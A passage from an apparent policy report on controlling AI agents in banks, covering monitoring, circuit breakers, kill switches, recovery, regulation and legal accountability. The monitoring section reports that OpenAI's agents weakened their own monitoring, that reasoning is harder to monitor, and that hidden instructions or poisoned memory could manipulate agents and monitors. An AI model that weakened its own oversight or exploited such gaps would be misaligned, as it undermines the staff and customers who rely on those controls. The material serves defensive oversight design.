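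A slow increase is harder to detect. If the ratio rises from 1.0 to 1.3 over six months, each month will look much like the last. The bank should therefore compare the agent's current behaviour with its behaviour at approval, as well as with the previous month's. Other useful signs are the first use of a permission, repeated requests after a refusal, and activity when the agent has no work to do.

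Someone has to be responsible for acting on these signs. Before the stock market opened on the day of its $460 million loss, Knight Capital's systems sent staff 97 emails about an error connected with the faulty software. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not act on them. The Board also suggests that people who did not help build an AI system should monitor it after launch, since they may judge it more objectively.

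### Using AI to watch AI

Simple counts won't reveal every error. An agent might open the right folder but misinterpret what it finds, and someone would have to read the record of the run to notice. If there are 2,000 runs a day and each record takes five minutes to read, reading them all would take about 167 hours of staff time a day.

A second AI model can read every run and pass the suspicious ones to staff. If it flags 2% of 2,000 runs, a person has 40 to read, which takes 3 hours and 20 minutes at five minutes each. The Board expects this kind of monitoring to become more necessary as firms use more agents, but says that firms and individuals remain accountable. The Asian Banker reports that some securities regulators are also experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems.

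It also reports that JPMorgan planned to deploy agents in 2026 that can run for hours. The bank's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, said that longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns. The longer an agent runs without a person checking it, the more its safety depends on automatic monitoring.

A monitoring model can make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both use the same underlying model. It also reads text that outsiders may have written, so hidden instructions could manipulate it too. Using a different underlying model reduces shared mistakes. The bank can limit the harm from manipulation by giving the monitor only a tool for raising alerts, though an attacker might still prevent it from raising one.

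The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning. A bank's monitor should also check what the agent did, using records from the systems it accessed. Because OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring while following routine instructions, the bank should keep the monitor's settings where the agent can't change them. It can test the monitor regularly with invented records of bad runs, and treat any halt in the monitor's reports as an alarm.

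A firm can also use monitoring results to adjust how much freedom the agent has. The Board suggests setting triggers for moving from one form of oversight to another. For example, if staff override more than 5% of the refund agent's proposals in a week, the bank could require approval for every refund until it has found the cause.

### How much harm can happen before shutdown

The earlier bound on losses, r × t, also applies to leaked records, where r is the most records the agent can leak per second and t is the time the bank needs to detect the leak and stop the agent. The table uses $20 per record, as assumed earlier.

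| Highest rate | Time to detect and stop | Most records lost | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 a second | 10 minutes | 30,000 | $600,000 |
| 50 a second | 10 seconds | 500 | $10,000 |
| 1 a second | 10 minutes | 600 | $12,000 |
| 1 a second | 8 hours | 28,800 | $576,000 |

Limiting the rate to one record a second would not slow the filing agent, because it handles 2,000 documents in an eight-hour day, or about one every 14 seconds. But under its original account, a limit of 50 records a second would let it copy all 1.2 million customers' records in 6 hours and 40 minutes. Copying that started at six on a Friday evening would finish before one in the morning.

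The time t has several parts. Suppose the bank's software checks the records every five minutes, a person takes four minutes to respond to an alert, and revoking access takes one minute. Then t could reach ten minutes, and faster monitoring software would remove at most five of them. To cut t to ten seconds, the bank needs a circuit breaker, which stops the agent automatically when a measure such as folders opened per minute passes a limit.

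A circuit breaker will sometimes stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. If this halts filing for an hour, clerks could file the 250 delayed documents by hand for about $125. A leak of 50 records a second would cost $60,000 in one minute. The bank should therefore accept many false stops for this agent and let the employee on duty stop it without a manager's permission.

The bound holds only if r is an enforced maximum, since an agent that usually reads slowly may speed up when something goes wrong. It also covers only harm that ends when the agent stops. If the agent has changed the code of a loan system, that system may keep making wrong decisions for months.

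### Shutting down and recovering

Jones Day lists kill switches for agents that act incorrectly as one of the notable themes of the OCC's framework for bank examiners. A kill switch needs to do more than tell the agent to stop, because an agent that has misread its task may also misread that instruction. Closing the program that runs the agent works better, but sub-agents may keep running and another system may restart the program.

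The bank should therefore begin by revoking every copy of the agent's credentials. Every new request will then fail, wherever it comes from.

The next task is to stop actions that the agent has already started. Emails may be waiting to go out, and a payment system may have a batch of transfers scheduled for later that day. Revoking the agent's credentials may not stop these actions, because the email and payment systems have already accepted its requests. The bank needs a way to find and hold everything that a particular agent has queued.

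Stopping an agent abruptly can also cause damage. For example, a bank might stop an agent that is moving a customer's savings after it has closed the old account but before it has opened the new one. JPMorgan Chase suggests that agents should be able, where appropriate, to pause, return to a known safe state, or hand the work to a person. In the savings example, the bank could have the agent open the new account and move the money before closing the old one, so that the customer always has an account.

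Before cleaning up, staff should save the audit trail, the agent's memory and the instructions it was using, because they will need these to work out what happened. Deleting a poisoned note in the memory could destroy the only evidence of where it came from. Hasty repairs can also make things worse. While Knight Capital was losing about $10 million a minute, its staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which caused those servers to run the old, faulty function too.

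To reverse the agent's changes, the bank could restore a backup from before the incident, but this would also erase the correct work that people and other systems have done since. If the agent changed 300 of 1.2 million records, it is usually better to use the audit trail to restore only those 300. Staff then have to check what other systems did with the wrong data. For example, if the agent entered a wrong address on Monday, the bank may have sent a card there on Tuesday.

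The bank also has to tell the people who can limit the harm. A supplier can revoke a token, and a receiving bank may be able to freeze a payment. Customers can watch for fraud if they know which of their details leaked. A prepared list of contacts helps, because finding the right person at another bank on a Sunday can take longer than stopping the agent.

Before restarting the agent, the bank should remove the cause of the harm and issue new credentials. It can then require human approval for every action at first and relax this requirement based on the results.

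### What the bank can't reverse

A bank can't undo a leak once someone has read the data. It can sometimes limit the damage, for example by replacing a leaked card number or password, but it can't replace a customer's date of birth or medical history. A leak that seems harmless may also become harmful later, when someone combines it with other data.

Payments can sometimes be reversed, but getting the money back depends on others. After Citibank paid Revlon's lenders by mistake, some of them refused to return about $500 million. A court sided with them in February 2021, and Citibank won on appeal only in September 2022. Citibank knew who had the money, but a bank whose agent has paid a fraudster may not.

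An agent's error can also lead customers to make decisions they cannot reverse. If the agent wrongly tells someone that their mortgage is approved, they may give notice on their flat. The bank can correct its records and pay compensation, but someone else may already have rented the flat.

### When a process depends on the agent

Stopping an agent also stops its work. The bank would need a little over four clerks working eight hours a day to replace the filing agent. If it has kept only two, they can file 960 documents a day, and the backlog will grow by 1,040 documents a day. After five working days, 5,200 documents will be waiting, perhaps including applications with legal deadlines.

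The clerks may also have lost practice. DIGIT mentions the deskilling of staff among the risks in the Financial Stability Board's final report. A bank can test its fallback by switching the agent off for a day when there is no emergency and counting the documents the clerks file and the errors they make. The fallback will also help if the AI model's supplier has an outage.

The effect of stopping an agent also depends on what the agent does. If a bank stops the agent that proposes fraud rules, the rules that staff have already approved keep working, and little changes for several days. If it stops an agent that releases fraud holds, honest customers' payments stay blocked until staff review them, and someone buying a house that afternoon could lose the purchase.

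This makes people hesitate to use the switch, which lengthens t. A kill switch with intermediate settings can help. The Financial Stability Board's definition of a kill switch includes gradual moves from autonomous to human operation. The bank could let the agent keep reviewing fraud holds but require a person to release each one. Payments would be slower, but employees would be more willing to use the switch before they were sure something was wrong.

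## What law and supervisors require

Few laws mention AI agents, but many apply because they cover the systems an agent uses and the customer data it can open. Regulators can fine a bank that breaks these laws, whatever software was involved. Most texts that deal specifically with agents are guidance. Supervisors draw on guidance when they examine a bank, but they generally can't penalise it merely for departing from that guidance.

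### Binding rules in the EU

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most EU financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to limit access to their ICT assets to what is needed for approved activities, which makes least privilege a legal duty. An EU bank would struggle to justify the filing agent's original account, even if no data had leaked.

When an agent leaks data or disrupts a system, the bank must decide whether the incident is "major". A major incident affects a critical service, which includes any service that needs a financial licence. It also either involves a malicious intrusion that could lead to data loss or crosses at least two of several thresholds, including more than 100,000 affected customers, costs above €100,000 and a harmful loss of data. The bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later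 than 24 hours after learning of it.

Whether DORA requires a bank to report a leak can therefore depend on the cause. Suppose the filing agent sends 500 customers' records to a stranger. If the agent followed a hidden instruction, the bank would probably have to treat the leak as a malicious intrusion and report it. The bank might not have to report it if the agent confused two addresses, because 500 records may cross only the threshold for data loss.

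Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data can be a breach even if it is accidental. A firm must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the affected customers if the risk to them is high. A firm that fails to meet its security or notification duties can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

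Even when a breach is too small to report, the bank has to document it. If the filing agent opens the wrong folder and no data leaves the bank, an internal record will probably be enough. But to show that no data left, the bank needs a log of what the agent did next.

The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk uses, which in finance are assessing individuals' creditworthiness and assessing risk or setting prices for life and health insurance. A bank using such a system must assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to December 2027.

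The EU AI Act classifies these agents by their purpose, so one that only sorts documents falls outside the high-risk rules even if it can open every credit file in the bank. Ranking agents by importance also overlooks what they can access, though DORA and the GDPR cover much of this gap.

### Binding rules in the US

The US has no federal equivalent of the GDPR, but the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial regulators to set standards for protecting customer information. The standards for banks call for a written security programme, access controls and oversight of service providers. The OCC relied partly on these standards when it fined Capital One $80 million.

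Regulators expect a bank to tell them as soon as possible if someone gains unauthorised access to sensitive customer information, and to tell customers if the information has been misused or misuse is reasonably possible. A separate rule gives banks 36 hours to report an incident that seriously disrupts their services. An agent that deleted a payments database would trigger this rule, but one that leaked customer records without disrupting services might not.

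The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Safeguards Rule covers mortgage brokers, finance companies and many other non-banks. It requires them to give each user access only to the customer information that user needs, so an agent's account must be limited to the information its task requires.

| Rule | What the firm must report | Deadline for telling the authority |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | A major incident | 4 hours after classifying it, and at most 24 hours after learning of it |
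| GDPR | A breach of personal data, unless risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after learning of it |
| US bank incident rule | A serious disruption of banking services | 36 hours after determining that it has happened |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | Unauthorised acquisition of at least 500 consumers' unencrypted data | 30 days after discovering it |

A bank that needs a week to reconstruct which data its agent read will miss most of these deadlines or have to report before it knows how many customers are affected.

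### The gap in US model-risk guidance

In April 2026, three US bank regulators, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank relies on a model that is wrong or misused. The new version excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). It also has little force for the models it covers, because banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it.

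Because of the exclusion, the guidance can cover only part of a process. Suppose an agent collects an applicant's documents, sends the figures to a conventional statistical model for a credit score, and writes to the applicant. The guidance covers the scoring model, but not the agent that chooses which figures to send. If the agent reads a monthly salary as a yearly one, even a well-tested model will return a wrong score.

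The regulators said in April that they would soon ask for public comment on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. The exclusion doesn't exempt agents from other requirements. Steptoe notes that the regulators still expected banks to use their existing risk management and governance to guide their controls on this technology.

### The OCC's six pillars

The OCC's framework of 4 November partly fills the gap, but only for examiners. It groups 16 topics under six pillars. The last column of the table shows how each pillar applies to the filing agent.

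| Pillar | What it covers | Example for the filing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the bank permits | A written purpose that includes filing and excludes email |
| Risk | The consequences of a wrong output or action | A possible leak of 1.2 million records |
| Control | Safeguards against unauthorised or unsafe actions | An account limited to the day's customers |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | A named owner who receives the alerts |
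| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures | A kill switch, and clerks who can file by hand |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls keep working | Regular attempts to make the agent open a forbidden folder |

The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, so an examiner would ask how the filing agent adds to risks the bank already manages, such as operational and compliance risk. This keeps responsibility with people who know those risks, but it may leave no single team aware of everything an agent can do. The OCC does not require banks to add up their AI risk across categories.

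The framework creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. But Jones Day points out that examiners may refer to it in upcoming examinations. An examiner who found an agent without a kill switch would have to connect the problem to an existing duty, such as the security standards for customer information, rather than to the framework alone. Banks will probably prepare for examiners' questions anyway, because building a kill switch is easier than arguing that none was required.

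State regulators, who supervise many smaller banks, received a similar framework in September from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors.

### Guidance outside the US

The Financial Stability Board's practices are voluntary everywhere. Orrick (2026) reports that the Board did not intend the June draft as an international standard or design it for the risks of frontier AI models, though some of its practices would help with those risks. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden still expects the practices to influence supervisors. That seems likely because the Board's members include the authorities that supervise the largest banks.

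The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on managing AI risk in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Firms should meet the expectations on governance and risk assessment from October 2027, and those on controls and staff capabilities by October 2028. Breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can take it into account when it judges how risky a firm is.

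Under the guidelines, a firm's risk assessment should consider how much autonomy an AI system has. Basic policies are enough where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm, as in drafting emails or summarising internal meeting notes, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. A firm could misuse this exception for an email agent that can open a whole mailbox, since the agent could leak the contents even if it writes emails well. But one of the basic policies MAS has in mind is restricting the entry of confidential or client information, so a firm that followed it could not give the agent an ordinary mailbox.

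The guidelines have little detail on agents so far. MAS will consult in 2027 on what further guidance firms need, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* in The Business Times. Two documents that MAS produced with the industry give more practical advice. One is a handbook from March, written by a consortium of 24 firms, which explains how to put AI risk management into practice and includes agentic AI in its scope.

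The other document, a July white paper called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, covers only agents and, like the first, is not binding. According to WongPartnership, it proposes how a firm should authorise an agent's actions, when a person should step in and what the firm should record for each decision. Tan (2026), in *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*, reports that MAS has also released open-source software that implements the proposal, so firms can try it.

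In a November 2024 circular, Hong Kong's securities regulator classed investment recommendations from generative AI as high-risk and told firms to have a person review each one before it reaches the client. This requirement would rule out an agent that advises clients by itself, but does not apply to one that files their documents.

Britain relies mostly on existing rules. Since March 2025, banks and insurers there have had to show that they can keep disruption to important services within set limits, even in severe scenarios. If a bank hands one of these services to an agent, it needs a fallback that keeps disruption within those limits when the bank switches the agent off.

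### What supervisors were asking in October 2026

Supervisors' questions can show their concerns before they write any rules. In October, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were asking large, mid-size and smaller banks what limits they place on AI systems and how they monitor and approve the systems' actions. They also asked whether banks can track and audit an agent's decisions, what stops an agent from exceeding its authority, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how the bank can shut down an autonomous system. This account comes from unnamed sources in a Reuters report, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026). The three agencies declined to comment.

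The questions Reuters reported fit what the OCC published three weeks later, which makes the report more credible. They were not entirely new, since *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) had already described examiners asking about governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine examinations. According to Reuters, US regulators were still gathering information and had not told banks what to do.

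Euro area supervisors were asking banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI, and to make sure they can switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. According to one source, some firms still had significant gaps. A bank that doesn't know which of its suppliers' products contain agents can't be sure it can switch them all off.

### How specific the rules should be

Like JPMorgan Chase, GFMA prefers proportionate controls to uniform ones. It asked the Financial Stability Board to keep its practices "principles-based, proportionate, and technology-neutral" and not to let its case studies become prescriptive rules.

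A uniform rule can be very wasteful. For example, human approval of every step would cost far more than the filing agent saves. Rules on a new technology also become outdated quickly. The Board dropped its "synthetic employees" advice after four months, and a law with the same wording would have taken much longer to change.

But a specific rule doesn't have to set the same limit for every firm or agent. The SEC's market access rule, for example, lets each broker set its own limits. A similar rule could require firms to set and enforce a cap on any agent that can move money. The refund agent might have a cap of $20,000 a day, and a corporate payments agent one of $20 million. The industry has a strong case against identical controls, but little of it applies to a rule like this.

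Better Markets, a US nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that a voluntary menu is too weak. The best reason to agree is that a bank doesn't bear all the harm its agent can do. If a customer's medical history leaks, the bank pays for notification letters and perhaps a settlement, but it doesn't bear the customer's loss of privacy. A bank that counts only its own losses will spend too little on controls, and one that spends more may fall behind its competitors. Michael Woodbridge of the consultancy Grant Thornton told Reuters that firms are often adopting the technology faster than they can put controls in place.

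Defenders of voluntary guidance can reply that binding laws on data and systems already punish the worst outcomes, and that examiners give the guidance some practical weight. This argument is stronger in the EU than in the US. DORA requires firms to restrict access before anything goes wrong, and the GDPR allows fines in proportion to a firm's turnover. American banks also have security standards, but their regulators have said they won't criticize banks for departing from the model-risk guidance, which doesn't cover agents.

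Another complaint is that the guidance calls for proportionate controls without defining "proportionate". Two banks could run the same filing agent, one with the narrow account and the other with access to all 1.2 million records, and both could call their controls proportionate. The OCC's wording allows this, since it states only that a bank's controls "could" increase with the potential consequences.

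Regulators can't write down the right controls for thousands of different agents, so examiners have to judge those case by case. But a regulator could require every bank to report how many customers' records each agent can open, whether it can send them outside the bank, and how much money it can move in a day. Examiners could then compare the two banks and ask the second why its agent needs 600 times as many records. Such a rule would add little work, because a bank needs these figures to manage its agents anyway.

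### Who answers for what an agent does

An agent can't own money or hold a licence, so a court can't make it pay compensation and a regulator can't discipline it. The firm is responsible for what its own agents do. MAS holds firms accountable for the AI in their services even if someone else built or runs it. According to Greenberg Traurig, outsourcing generally doesn't shift a bank's accountability under the OCC's framework either. A bank also remains responsible for complying with the law when an AI system rather than an employee takes the improper action, according to the National Law Review.

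A case from outside finance shows that a company may be held responsible for what its AI tells customers. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but a bank whose agent tells a borrower to skip a payment should expect the same argument to fail.

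Responsibility is less settled for customers' own agents, since the bank did not choose them and can't set their limits. In The Straits Times' *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, the head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, asks who is responsible if such an agent goes beyond its instructions.

Whether a named manager is also held responsible depends on the country. The EU's DORA makes a firm's management body ultimately responsible for ICT risk. In Britain, regulators can fine a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

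British regulators can hold managers personally responsible for how their bank oversees its suppliers. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system run by SABIS, a company in the same group. The system failed, and many customers could not use their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, partly because he had not made sure that TSB properly checked whether SABIS was ready. A manager who accepts a supplier's word that its AI agent is safe takes a similar risk, though the TSB case did not involve an AI agent.

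The US has no comparable regime of named responsibilities for bank managers, though regulators can fine or ban individuals. One question in an American Banker opinion piece is whether a bank could name the individual, not a committee, accountable for each agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call.

Banks hold suppliers to account mainly through contracts. Steptoe suggests that banks look for terms that cover notice of material changes to the AI, the use of bank data for training, incident notification and how losses are divided. The National Law Review adds the right to monitor, test, restrict or terminate the service. Notice of changes matters because a supplier's software update can turn an ordinary product into an agent, leaving the bank's risk assessment out of date.

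A bank may recover only a small part of a loss under its contract with a supplier. Suppose the bank pays a supplier $300,000 a year for the filing agent, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees. If a fault in the agent leaks all 1.2 million records and the loss is $24 million, as estimated earlier, the bank bears $23.7 million itself. A large bank may negotiate a higher limit, but a small supplier might go bankrupt before it paid. The bank therefore can't rely on the contract instead of restricting what the agent's account can access.

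Some laws apply directly to suppliers. The GDPR lets authorities fine a company that processes personal data for a bank. Under DORA, EU authorities oversee the suppliers they consider critical to the financial sector, and in November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. US bank regulators can examine companies that perform certain services for banks.

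A bank may have no contract with the company whose model its agent runs on. Many software suppliers build their products on another company's model, so a fault in that model can affect a bank that didn't know it depended on that company. The bank can ask its supplier to name the model's developer and pass on the developer's warnings. It can also keep the power to revoke the agent's credentials without anyone else's cooperation.
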